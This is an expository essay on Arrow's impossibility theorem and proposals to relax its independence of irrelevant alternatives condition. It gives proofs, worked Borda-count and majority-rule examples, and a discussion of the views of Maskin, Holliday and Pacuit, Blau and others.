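# Relaxing Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives when aggregating human values

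## Rankings, voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is a result in social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow set it out in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He showed that when there are three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into one group ranking can meet every condition on a short list, though each condition looks modest on its own. Earlier writers on voting had studied the properties of particular methods. Arrow instead began with properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

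### The framework

Let X be the set of all alternatives, which can be candidates, public projects, distributions of income, or anything else a group might have to choose among. Each of n people, numbered 1 to n, ranks the alternatives from best to worst, possibly with ties. A ranking is complete, meaning that for any two alternatives the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. It is also transitive, meaning that someone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, finds x at least as good as z.

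A profile is a list of every person's ranking of all the alternatives. There are 13 ways to rank three alternatives if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 different profiles. A social welfare function is a rule that assigns a social ranking to each profile. It has to cover many profiles, not just the actual one, because Arrow imagined a group choosing its rule before anyone knows what the members will prefer. Independence, the condition at the centre of the dispute, compares a rule's result at one profile with its result at another, so it would constrain nothing if there were only one profile.

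Rankings carry only ordinal information, which is information about order. Suppose Ann values tea, coffee and water at 10, 9 and 0, while Bob values them at 10, 1 and 0. Their rankings are identical, even though Ann only slightly prefers tea to coffee and Bob strongly prefers it. This difference is cardinal information, which rankings omit. Arrow left it out on purpose because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. Without some such comparison, nobody can tell how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's opposite preference. Amartya Sen later proved that Arrow's impossibility result remains even with cardinal utilities, unless they can also be compared between people.

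### Majority rule and the Borda count

Majority rule compares alternatives two at a time. It ranks x above y if more people prefer x to y than prefer y to x, and ranks them as tied if the numbers are equal. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, for two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and lets one extra supporter break a tie.

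The trouble starts with a third alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785, and three people are enough to produce it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

In a group of three, persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so whichever alternative the group picks, a majority prefers another.

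Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda favoured a method that uses each person's whole ranking. Ramon Lull had proposed it in the thirteenth century, and Nicholas of Cusa later recommended it for electing Holy Roman Emperors. Under the Borda count, each person gives an alternative one point for every alternative they rank below it, and society ranks the alternatives by their totals. With four alternatives, the points from first place to last are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

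| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (A, B, C, D) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 (B, A, C, D) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 3 (B, A, C, D) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda score | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The social ranking is B, A, C, D. The Borda count always yields a ranking because it orders alternatives by their point totals, and numerical order cannot cycle. In Condorcet's example, every alternative gets three points, so all three tie.

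The two rules can disagree even when majority rule gives a valid ranking. Grossi describes a stylised American presidential election with 100,000 voters and four candidates, in which 51,000 voters prefer Gore to Bush and Gore also beats each of the other two. The Borda count elects Bush, by 246,000 points to 200,000, because nearly all of Gore's voters put Bush second, while most of Bush's voters put Gore third, behind Buchanan.

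### The five conditions

Rᵢ denotes person i's ranking, where x Rᵢ y means that i finds x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y means that i strictly prefers x to y. R and P without a subscript denote the social ranking and the social strict preference. The social welfare function f maps the individual rankings to the social one, so R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ). A prime marks a second profile and its social ranking, so R′ = f(R₁′, …, Rₙ′).

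| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile. | f(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for every list of n rankings of X. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a complete and transitive ranking. | For all x, y, z: x R y or y R x; and if x R y and y R z, then x R z. |
| Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society. | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y. |
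| No dictator | Nobody's strict preferences prevail in every case. | There is no j such that, at every profile and for all x and y, x Pⱼ y implies x P y. |
| Independence | The social comparison of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y. | If Rᵢ and R′ᵢ agree on {x, y} for every i, then R and R′ agree on {x, y}. |

The Borda count violates the last of these conditions. If person 1 in the table of points moves B from second place to last, so that their list reads A, C, D, B, then B falls from 8 points to 6 while A stays at 7, and A now stands above B in the social ranking. Yet person 1 still prefers A to B, and the other two still prefer B to A. The only change is that person 1 now ranks C and D above B.

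Majority rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives because it compares two alternatives using only people's preferences between those two. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) point out in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that it meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity of the result. A rule that copies person 1's ranking violates only non-dictatorship, and a rule that returns the same ranking whatever people prefer violates only Pareto. So giving up any one of Arrow's conditions makes some rule possible, though not necessarily one that anybody would want.

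"Dictator" is a slightly misleading technical term. The group's ranking always follows a dictator's strict preferences, but when the dictator is indifferent, the rule may consult other people. Mossel and Tamuz (2018), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, give the example of a company whose chief executive decides between any two options when she prefers one. When she has no preference, the decision may pass to a subordinate for one pair and to a majority vote of the staff for another. Such a decision rule can satisfy independence, Pareto and transitivity together, but it is still a dictatorship in Arrow's sense.

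### The theorem and a proof

According to Arrow's theorem, no social welfare function satisfies all of unrestricted domain, social ordering, Pareto, no dictator and independence when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people.

Arrow's 1951 statement of his theorem contained a mistake, which Julian Blau pointed out in 1957, and today's version comes from the 1963 second edition of Arrow's book. Cato (2013), in *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem*, traces the standard proof to that edition and to Sen's work of 1970. The proof first shows that a group that can settle one comparison can settle all of them, and then that any group with that power contains a smaller group that also has it.

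The proof needs two definitions. A group G is *decisive* for x over y if society prefers x to y whenever all members of G do, whatever the others think. G is *almost decisive* for x over y if society prefers x to y whenever all members of G do and everyone else prefers y to x. Being almost decisive is the weaker condition because it covers only the case where everyone outside G disagrees with G.

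#### Power over one pair spreads to every pair

Suppose G is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be any third alternative. Unrestricted domain permits any profile, so consider one of this form:

- Members of G rank x above y and y above z.
- Everyone else ranks y above x and y above z, and may order x and z in any way.

Society prefers x to y because G is almost decisive and everyone outside G disagrees with it. Society prefers y to z by Pareto, so by transitivity it prefers x to z.

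So far, the conclusion holds only for profiles in which y is ranked where the construction put it. Under independence, the social comparison of x and z depends only on how people order x and z, so the position of y makes no difference. Society therefore prefers x to z in every profile in which all members of G do, whatever the others prefer. This means G is fully decisive for x over z.

The same argument lets us replace x, the other member of the pair, with z. Let G's members rank z above x and x above y, while everyone else ranks both z and y above x and orders those two freely. Society prefers z to x by Pareto, and x to y because G prevails on that pair, so it prefers z to y. By independence, this preference doesn't depend on where anyone ranks x, so G is decisive for z over y.

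These two moves can reach any pair. Starting with power for x over y, G gains power for x over z, then y over z, then y over x, then z over x. A further step from x over z makes G fully decisive for x over y. The same replacements extend G's power to new alternatives. Each move applies independence once. This spread of power, which Gaertner's *Arrow's impossibility result* (2006) describes as contagion, is the harder part of the proof.

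#### A decisive group contains a smaller one

Pareto guarantees that at least one decisive group exists, namely everybody. Take any decisive group G with two or more members, divide it into two non-empty parts G₁ and G₂, and consider this profile:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | x | y | z |
| G₂ | y | z | x |
| Everyone else, if anyone | z | x | y |

This is Condorcet's cycle with groups in place of people. All members of G prefer y to z, so society does too. The social ranking must be complete, so there are two possibilities for x and z.

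Only G₁ ranks x above z, so if society prefers x to z, it agrees with G₁ against everyone else. By *independence*, society then prefers x to z in every profile with the same split over x and z, so G₁ is almost decisive for x over z.

If society does not prefer x to z, then z is socially at least as good as x. Since y is socially better than z, y is socially better than x by transitivity. Only the members of G₂ rank y above x. By *independence*, the same social ranking again holds in every profile with the same split over x and y, so G₂ is almost decisive for y over x.

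Either way, a smaller group is almost decisive over some pair, so by the first stage it is decisive over all pairs. (UC San Diego's lecture notes *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2011) start the first stage from full decisiveness. This leaves a small gap, because the shrinking argument proves only that the smaller group is almost decisive. Gaertner avoids the gap by starting from a group that is almost decisive.) Repeating the division makes the group smaller each time. Because the number of people is finite, the process ends with one person who is decisive over every pair and is therefore a dictator.

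Arrow's theorem requires a finite number of people. Cato notes that with infinitely many people, some rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, as Blau first discovered. One can keep removing people from an infinite decisive group without ever reaching a single individual.

#### Where the Borda count escapes

The proof uses independence in the same way each time. It derives a social preference between two alternatives at one specially constructed profile, then extends that preference to every profile in which each person ranks the two as before. A rule that avoids the theorem's conclusion by relaxing independence must block this extension in at least one case.

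A Borda count with three people and three alternatives illustrates this. The decisive group is everybody, split into G₁ (persons 1 and 2) and G₂ (person 3). Persons 1 and 2 rank x, y, z, and person 3 ranks y, z, x. The Borda scores are 4 for x, 4 for y and 1 for z, so society prefers x to z, as persons 1 and 2 do, while person 3 prefers z to x. Under independence, persons 1 and 2 would therefore be almost decisive for x over z.

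But if persons 1 and 2 rank x, z, y instead, and person 3 ranks z, y, x, then x and z tie at 4 points each, even though all three people order x and z as before. The result changes because the Borda count depends on where y is ranked, which independence forbids. Persons 1 and 2 therefore cannot always decide between x and z, so the shrinking argument fails at its first division and does not produce a dictator.

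### The ways out

There are four main ways to avoid Arrow's conclusion. The first is to restrict the domain of preferences. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule yields a ranking if the number of voters is odd, the alternatives lie along a line, say from political left to right, and each person likes them less the further they lie to either side of a favourite. The second is to accept a social relation that is not fully transitive instead of a full ranking. The third is to collect richer information than rankings, such as grades in a language that everyone uses in the same way, or utilities that are comparable between people. The fourth is to relax independence. Maskin (2025) does this in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* to let the strength of people's preferences count, and proves that his weaker condition and several other axioms together single out the Borda count.

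## What independence requires, and whether it should be required

### A condition on pairs of profiles

If each person's ordering of x and y is the same in two profiles, independence requires the social ordering of x and y to be the same in both. It doesn't restrict any single social ranking on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Condorcet's cycle and a second profile.

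| | First profile | Second profile | Order of A and C in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C | A above C |
| Person 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B | C above A |
| Person 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A | C above A |

Only B's position relative to A and C differs between the two profiles, so independence requires the same social comparison of A and C in both. Under majority rule, C beats A by two to one in both profiles. The Borda count ties them in the first but puts C ahead by three points to two in the second.

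Arrow himself stated the condition in terms of choice. Let S be any set of alternatives that might be available, and let society choose the members of S that it ranks highest. If every individual ranks the members of S the same way in two profiles, society must choose the same members of S in both. When S contains just x and y, this is the pairwise condition. Holliday and Pacuit (2021) prove in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* that the two versions are equivalent as long as social preferences never cycle.

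In 1952 the economist Ian Little objected to linking results at different profiles at all. He argued that if tastes change we have "a new world and a new order", and no reason to expect the new order to resemble the old one. Taken literally, his objection would rule out every condition that connects profiles, including the weaker ones that people propose in place of independence. Most critics of Arrow accept that the social comparison of x and y should stay the same when enough about the profile does, but they deny that keeping each person's ranking of x and y the same is enough.

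Independence also restricts less than its usual summary suggests, because it limits which *preferences* may affect the comparison of x and y but still allows facts about x and y themselves to count. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a transfer from Peter to Paul is proposed. Paul favours it and Peter opposes it. Now suppose Paul is rich and Peter is poor, and the proposal is still to take from Peter and give to Paul. Their preferences follow the same pattern as before, yet independence allows a rule to approve the first transfer and reject the second, because the two transfers involve different pairs of alternatives. Only a stronger condition, which requires a rule to treat all pairs alike, would forbid this.

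### Other conditions with the same name

At least three other conditions go by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" or something close to it.

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's independence | People's preferences involving other alternatives | The social order of x and y |
| Menu independence | Which alternatives are available | The social ranking of those that remain |
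| Nash's condition | Which agreements are available, with the solution still among them | The solution |
| Luce's condition | Which options one person can choose from | The ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and y |

**Menu independence.** A menu is the set of alternatives that can be chosen on a given occasion. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) let the social ranking depend on the menu as well as on people's preferences. They therefore have to state menu independence as a separate axiom, under which removing alternatives from the menu leaves the ranking of the rest unchanged. Arrow assumed this implicitly, because his framework has one social ranking of all the alternatives and uses the same ranking for every menu.

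Amartya Sen gave an example in 1993 of a sensible person who violates menu independence. A polite dinner guest would rather take nothing than take the last apple in the fruit basket, but would take that apple if there were a second one. Adding the second apple reverses the guest's preference between taking the first and taking nothing. Peitler and Schlag suggest that fairness between people might likewise depend on what is feasible. But giving up menu independence does not by itself get around Arrow's theorem, since Sen showed that the impossibility remains if independence holds in its pairwise form.

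John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining selects one agreement from those available to the parties. Nash required that removing other agreements not change the selection, as long as the selected agreement is still available and the outcome if talks fail stays the same. This condition concerns only the selected agreement, whereas menu independence covers the whole ranking.

Nash's solution satisfies his condition but violates Arrow's. It selects the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. If x would give Ann a gain of 4 and Bob a gain of 1, while y would give them 1 and 3, the products are 4 and 3, so x ranks higher. If y would instead give Bob a gain of 5, y ranks higher, although Ann still prefers x and Bob still prefers y.

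Sen's *property α* extends the idea to choice in general by requiring that whatever is chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Holliday and Pacuit prove that no voting method can satisfy property α and also follow the majority whenever there are only two candidates. In Condorcet's cycle, whichever candidate wins, a majority prefers one of the other two, so the winner would lose to that candidate if the third withdrew.

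The psychologist Duncan Luce studied how one person chooses when the choice is partly random. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, Luce's condition implies that they will still do so when juice is also on offer. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) start from this condition, which characterises Luce's 1959 model, to describe an imprecise decision maker. Experiments can test whether people's choices fit Luce's condition, but they cannot test Arrow's in the same way, because Arrow's is a requirement on rules for combining preferences. Evidence that people violate Luce's condition is therefore not evidence against Arrow's. Pattanaik and Barrett, who study group decisions among people who choose at random, assume Luce's condition and a probabilistic version of Arrow's as two separate conditions.

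### Arrow's own examples

Arrow meant the following example to support independence, and it shows how independence differs from menu independence. Voters 1 and 2 rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and voter 3 ranks them z, w, x, y. The table gives the Borda scores for this election and for two variations.

| | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four candidates | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
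| y removed, points counted afresh | 4 | – | 4 | 1 |
| All four, but voters 1 and 2 move y to last | 7 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

Candidate x wins the original election. If y then withdraws, we could keep the original ranking and cross y out, which leaves x ahead of z by 7 points to 5. This method automatically satisfies menu independence. It violates Arrow's independence, because in the last row of the table x loses its lead over z when voters 1 and 2 lower y, even though nobody changes their order of x and z.

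The other way is to count the points afresh among the three remaining candidates. Then x and z tie, so menu independence fails. Yet this method satisfies independence as Peitler and Schlag formulate it, with the menu held fixed and no influence allowed to preferences about anything outside it. Once y is off the menu, nobody's opinion of y makes any difference. (The recount still fails the pairwise form, because candidates who remain on the menu, such as w, can affect how x compares with z. Peitler and Schlag note that the pairwise form follows from theirs only if menu independence holds as well.)

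Arrow objected that deleting y should not change the result, but that under the Borda count it produces a tie. The tie appears only if someone recounts the points without y, which Arrow's framework does not provide for, since his rules always rank the full set of alternatives. Holliday and Pacuit consider four possible readings of Arrow's passage. Only one fits his official definitions, and on that reading x still wins, so his conclusion is false.

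Arrow's better-known example has the same problem. A candidate dies after the votes are in, and Arrow argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. He then restated the point as a comparison between two sets of individual rankings. But a candidate's death changes which candidates are available, and there is no reason to think it changes anyone's ranking.

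Bengt Hansson concluded in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman disagreed in 1991. Holliday and Pacuit's charitable interpretation, which is close to one that Bordes and Tideman gave, is that Arrow may have had in mind a stronger condition. Under this condition, if each voter ranks x and z the same way in two elections, the collective ranking of x and z must also be the same in both, even if different candidates are standing. The Borda count does violate that condition in Arrow's example. It is hard to tell from the text what Arrow intended. His theorem holds either way, because the proof relies only on the condition about two profiles, but his examples give that condition little support.

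### How much the comparison may use

Independence is the strictest of a series of possible limits on what may affect the social comparison of x and y. Each row of this table adds to what the rows above it allow.

| What the comparison of x and y may use | A rule that uses it |
|---|---|
| Each person's order of x and y | Majority rule |
| That order and the rank gap | Borda count |
| The ranks of x and y | Plurality rule |
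| Everyone's whole ranking | Instant-runoff voting |
| Everyone's utilities | Adding up utilities |

The rank gap is the number of places between two alternatives in one person's ranking. It is the same for someone who ranks x first and y third as for someone who ranks x third and y fifth. The Borda count treats these two people alike when it compares x with y, but plurality rule does not, because it counts only first places. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly drops the alternative with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the voters' next choices, so the comparison of x and y can depend on how people rank alternatives far from either in their rankings.

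Maskin (2020), in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition*, relaxes independence by letting the comparison of x and y depend on which alternatives a person places between them. His later version, which he also calls modified independence, lets it depend only on how many there are. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* recommends replacing independence with a condition like the later one. Someone who finds independence too strict can therefore relax it a little and still rule out plurality voting and any use of utilities.

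The table treats two ways of admitting more information as one. The rank gap adds information about alternatives other than x and y, while utilities add information about x and y themselves, and a rule that sums utilities needs no other information. Grades such as "good" and "poor" work the same way. If society ranks alternatives by their median grade, the comparison of x and y depends only on the grades people give those two, and the rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But people must mean the same thing by the same grade. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if their standards can differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies again. Sen has a similar result for utilities that can't be compared between people.

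### Stopping spoilers

A spoiler is a candidate whose presence makes another candidate lose, usually by splitting the vote. The most popular argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers, which Maskin illustrates with two scenarios loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries.

| Share of voters | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
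| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

In scenario 1, Trump wins under plurality rule with 40% of first places, against 35% for Kasich and 25% for Rubio, even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. In scenario 2, the 25% who ranked Rubio first have moved him to last, and Kasich wins with 60% of first places.

The figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Holliday and Pacuit cite an NBC News/*Wall Street Journal* poll from March 2016 in which 30% of respondents made Trump their first choice, more than any other candidate. In head-to-head questions, 57% preferred Cruz to him, 57% Kasich and 56% Rubio.

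Independence prevents the spoiler effect. In scenario 2, 60% of voters rank Kasich first and everyone else ranks him second, so almost any reasonable rule will put him above Trump. Every voter orders Kasich and Trump the same way in both scenarios, so independence requires Kasich to rank above Trump in scenario 1 too, which makes plurality rule unacceptable.

Runoff elections violate independence in much the same way. If the middle group has 35% of the voters and the last group has 25%, Trump and Rubio reach the second round in scenario 1, and Trump wins 65% to 35%. In scenario 2, Kasich still wins outright with 60%.

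Each step of this argument is sound, but the argument needs a much weaker condition than independence. Rubio moves from above both rivals to below both, and no voter ever places him between them. A condition that forbids a change in the social order of Kasich and Trump in such cases would be enough, and Maskin's modified independence is such a condition. The Borda count satisfies it, even though it violates independence. For every 100 voters, Kasich leads Trump by 135 points to 115 in scenario 1 and by 160 to 140 in scenario 2, a lead of 20 points in both.

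How much this answer achieves depends on what counts as a spoiler. In ordinary speech, a spoiler is someone who enters a race, which changes the set of candidates. Arrow's set of candidates is fixed, so Maskin treats a candidate who does not run as one whom everybody ranks last. He defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the winner by rising from last place to first on some ballots. Holliday and Pacuit use a broader definition, and object that the Borda count satisfies modified independence but still allows spoilers in their sense. Their objection counts against modified independence as a complete remedy, but it doesn't show that the remedy has to be Arrow's condition, since they reject that too.

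### Saving information

If independence holds, a group can compare two alternatives, x and y, by asking each member only which of the two they prefer. With ten alternatives, the Borda count may need answers to as many as 17 such questions per person, because x and y must each also be compared with the other eight. It also requires somebody to decide which ten alternatives are on the list. That is a small matter in an election, where the ballot supplies the list, but a serious one in a choice among states of society, where the conceivable alternatives have no obvious end.

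In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow turned this practical advantage into a matter of principle, arguing that social judgments should rest on observable behaviour. People's choices reveal their preferences among the available alternatives, but nobody can observe their preferences about unavailable ones, so he concluded that social choice should ignore those preferences.

Even if both premises are true, Arrow's observability argument supports, at most, a rule that ignores unavailable alternatives, which is weaker than independence. As Hansson pointed out, the argument concerns one given set of available alternatives, while Arrow's condition applies to every subset of them. The political scientist Gerry Mackie made a related point with the American presidential election of 2000. Independence requires the comparison of Bush and Gore to ignore what voters think of Ralph Nader as well as what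 they think of Abraham Lincoln. Ignoring Lincoln seems right, but Nader was on the ballot, and voters' preferences about him were just as observable as their preferences about Bush and Gore. Mackie argues that "irrelevant" has two meanings here. In the everyday sense it describes unavailable alternatives, which makes independence seem plausible, but in Arrow's condition it describes every alternative other than the two being compared.

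### Keeping out unverifiable claims

Another worry is that a rule that responds to how strongly people feel has to rely on claims nobody can check. Maskin wants intensity to count, but he raises this objection to using utilities. If a man says he prefers x to y, we can offer him the choice and see which he takes. No comparable test exists for the claim that he prefers x *twice as much*. Offering him lotteries comes closest, but that measures his attitude to risk, and it is doubtful that this should affect, say, the choice of a president. People also have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel, even when there are only two alternatives.

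These are good reasons for asking people only for rankings, but Arrow's framework already does that even before it imposes independence. If someone ranks x above z and z above y, we can test each of those preferences by offering a choice, just as we can test whether they prefer x to y. The rank gap is a count of such preferences. So the objection to utilities gives no reason to discard part of a ranking once a group has collected it. People can misreport rankings too, and some rules reward them for it, but that incentive problem has little to do with whether preferences can be verified in principle.

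### Evidence about how much people care

The main argument against independence is that it makes a rule ignore how much is at stake for people, even when their rankings give some indication of it. Suppose 100 people rank 100 alternatives. 51 people rank y first and x second, and the other 49 rank x first and y last. Now suppose the 49 move y from last to second. Independence requires the social order of x and y to be the same in both cases, although the 49 put 98 alternatives between x and y in the first case and none in the second.

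One of the argument's two premises is that the strength of people's preferences matters to what society should prefer. Many people would deny this about elections, where each vote is supposed to count equally however passionate the voter. Maskin replies that Arrow's framework also covers welfare economics, where the alternatives are policies and intensity is central. This seems fair, since Arrow proposed a condition for social choice in general.

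The other premise is that rankings contain evidence of how strong preferences are. Maskin argues that a person's preference between x and y is stronger on average when a third alternative lies between them, provided an observer has no prior reason to distinguish the alternatives. This claim compares only one person's preferences with each other. A rule that weighs Ann's preferences against Bob's must also assume that a gap of a given size in the ranking means roughly the same strength of preference for both, and nothing in their rankings can confirm that. Arrow's doubts about comparing one person's utility with another's therefore apply, in a milder form, to the Borda count.

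A defender of independence could also argue that a rule can take account of what is at stake by using facts about the alternatives, without using people's rankings. If one policy would result in someone's death, as in a kindergarten example that Peitler and Schlag retell, independence allows the rule to rank that policy lower for that reason. This is true of independence alone, but combined with Arrow's other conditions, it implies a dictator, and such facts can then affect the social ranking only where the dictator is indifferent.

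Holliday and Pacuit reject independence for a reason unrelated to intensity. They start from a 2014 theorem by John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn, which may offer the most attractive case *for* independence. Patty and Penn proved that independence is equivalent to requiring that when one voter swaps two neighbouring candidates on her ballot, the social comparison can change only between those two candidates. It is hard to see at first why swapping a and c should affect the comparison between a and b.

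Holliday and Pacuit answer with three voters who rank the candidates a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, so a is the clear winner. If the second voter swaps a and c, a majority prefers c to a, and the result is Condorcet's cycle, in which each candidate has the same claim as the others. Any rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike must then stop ranking a above b, although no one has changed their mind about a and b. On this view, a two-to-one majority can be enough for victory in one election and not in another, depending on whether the majorities form a cycle. Patty and Penn themselves wrote in 2019 that they do not find independence compelling for elections, though they do for decisions that weigh several criteria.

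## Relaxations that stay close to pairwise comparison

The most cautious way to relax independence is to let the social comparison of x and y also depend on a few other alternatives. Julian Blau proved in 1971 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds under this weaker condition.

### Three alternatives at a time

Suppose there are at least four alternatives. Blau's condition requires society's ranking of any m alternatives to depend only on how people rank those m. When m = 2, this is Arrow's condition. When m is the total number of alternatives, every social welfare function satisfies it, as Coban and Sanver point out in *Social Choice without the Pareto Principle under Weak Independence*. The values in between look like compromises. When m = 3, it seems that society's order of x and y could change when somebody changes their mind about z, because z belongs to the set {x, y, z}.

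But x and y also belong to the set {x, y, w}, which doesn't contain z. If the condition holds for both sets, neither z nor w can make a difference. To prove this, take any two profiles, 1 and 2, in which each person orders x and y the same way, and build a third profile that bridges them. In the bridge, each person keeps their order of x and y, places z relative to those two as in profile 1, and places w relative to them as in profile 2. If z and w end up in the same gap, they can go in either order. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule gives a result for this profile. Then:

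- Everyone ranks x, y and z the same way in profile 1 and in the bridge, so society orders x and y the same way in both.
- Everyone ranks x, y and w the same way in the bridge and in profile 2, so society orders x and y the same way in both.

Society therefore orders x and y the same way in profiles 1 and 2, as ordinary independence requires.

| | Profile 1 | Bridge | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
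| Ann | x, z, y, w | w, x, z, y | w, x, y, z |
| Bob | y, x, w, z | y, w, x, z | z, y, w, x |
| Borda scores of x and y | 5 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

Ann always prefers x to y, and Bob always prefers y to x. But the Borda count ranks x above y in profile 1, ties them in the bridge, and ranks y above x in profile 2. So it violates the three-alternative condition too.

The same argument works for larger sets. If m is smaller than the total number of alternatives, at least two alternatives lie outside any set of m − 1, and they can take the places of z and w. So the condition for m implies the condition for m − 1, and repeating this step gives the condition for pairs. Arrow's theorem therefore applies for every m smaller than the total.

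Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly avoided the collapse by weakening Blau's condition, which applies to every set of m alternatives. Theirs requires only that, for each pair, people's preferences over *some* set smaller than the set of all alternatives settle the pair's social order. If preferences over {x, y, z} settle the order of x and y, preferences over {x, y, w} need not, so the argument for the collapse fails. Some rules satisfy this condition and Pareto without having a dictator. But Campbell and Kelly later showed that even a much weaker version excludes rules that treat all people alike and all alternatives alike, which is a serious drawback in most elections.

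### A single profile

Ian Little's objection goes much further than Blau's change. He argued that nothing should link a society's judgments at different profiles. Paul Samuelson pressed the same objection in 1967. Unlike Arrow, he and Abram Bergson had in mind a social welfare function that ranks states of society given the preferences people actually have. Samuelson thought that how the ranking would look if people wanted other things was irrelevant to making the actual society as well off as possible.

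Arrow's proof needs more than one profile, but economists proved impossibility theorems for the single-profile case too. Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, credit the early ones to Parks, Hammond, Kemp and Ng, Pollak, Roberts and Rubinstein. Parks published his in 1976, as did Kemp and Ng. The theorems keep Pareto and the demand for a complete and transitive social ranking, but they replace independence with a condition that operates inside the one profile:

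*Neutrality* requires that if each person orders x and y the same way as z and w, then society does too.

Independence carries a social preference over to another profile, whereas neutrality carries it over to another pair of alternatives. The single-profile theorems also require the profile to be diverse. Arrow's proof constructs the patterns of preferences it needs by moving to new profiles, but with just one profile, those patterns must already be present among the alternatives. If they are, the theorems imply that society has a dictator.

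The proof is short for two people. Suppose that neither is ever indifferent, and that Ann ranks some three alternatives x, y, z while Bob ranks them z, x, y. Society prefers x to y by Pareto, and there are two possibilities for y and z.

- If society finds y at least as good as z, then by transitivity it prefers x to z. Ann prefers x to z and Bob disagrees, so Ann has prevailed over Bob on one pair. By neutrality, she prevails on every pair on which they disagree.
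- If society prefers z to y, then Bob has prevailed over Ann on one pair, and by neutrality he prevails on all of them.

Pareto settles the pairs on which the two people agree, so one of them is a dictator. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* gives a separate version for any larger number of people. It states that this version needs a stronger and less common assumption, which combines neutrality with monotonicity. Roughly, if x beats y, then z must beat w whenever everyone who prefers x to y also prefers z to w.

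A defender of Little and Samuelson can reject neutrality. Suppose Ann and Bob share ten loaves of bread, and each cares only about getting more. Ann prefers having all ten to having nine, and nine to none. Bob ranks each pair of divisions the opposite way. Now suppose society judges it better for Ann to have nine loaves and Bob one than for Ann to have all ten. By neutrality, society must also judge it better for Bob to have all ten than for Ann to have nine and Bob one. Anyone who cares how evenly the bread is shared will find this absurd.

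Denying that preferences are diverse enough is much less promising. If some of the bread can go to waste, it is easy to produce the pattern of preferences used in the proof. Let x give Ann six loaves and Bob three, let y give them five and two, and let z give them one and nine. From best to worst, Ann ranks these x, y, z and Bob ranks them z, x, y.

So rejecting neutrality does provide an escape from the impossibility, while dropping the links between profiles is not enough. But if neutrality is rejected, somebody must supply the ethical judgments that distinguish one pair of alternatives from another, since people's rankings do not contain them. That may be acceptable when an economist evaluates distributions of income. It is hard to accept in an election, where most people think a rule should not favour some candidates over others.

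### Ties but no reversals

When everyone's order of x and y stays the same, independence forbids society from switching from preferring x to either preferring y or finding the two equally good. In 1976, Campbell proposed forbidding only the reversal. Under this *weak independence*, if society prefers x to y at one profile, it must find x at least as good as y at every profile where each person orders x and y the same way. The Borda count still violates weak independence, since it reversed x and y in the example of Ann and Bob.

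In *Twitching Weak Dictators*, Baigent (1987) observed that earlier attempts to escape Arrow's theorem by weakening transitivity had always kept independence. They replaced dictators with individuals or groups who had vetoes. Baigent instead kept the full social ranking and weakened independence, and got a similar result. Any social welfare function that satisfies weak independence and Pareto has a *weak dictator*, someone whose preference for x over y guarantees that society ranks x at least as high as y. Baigent stated this for three or more alternatives, but Campbell and Kelly (2000) showed that it fails for three and holds for four or more.

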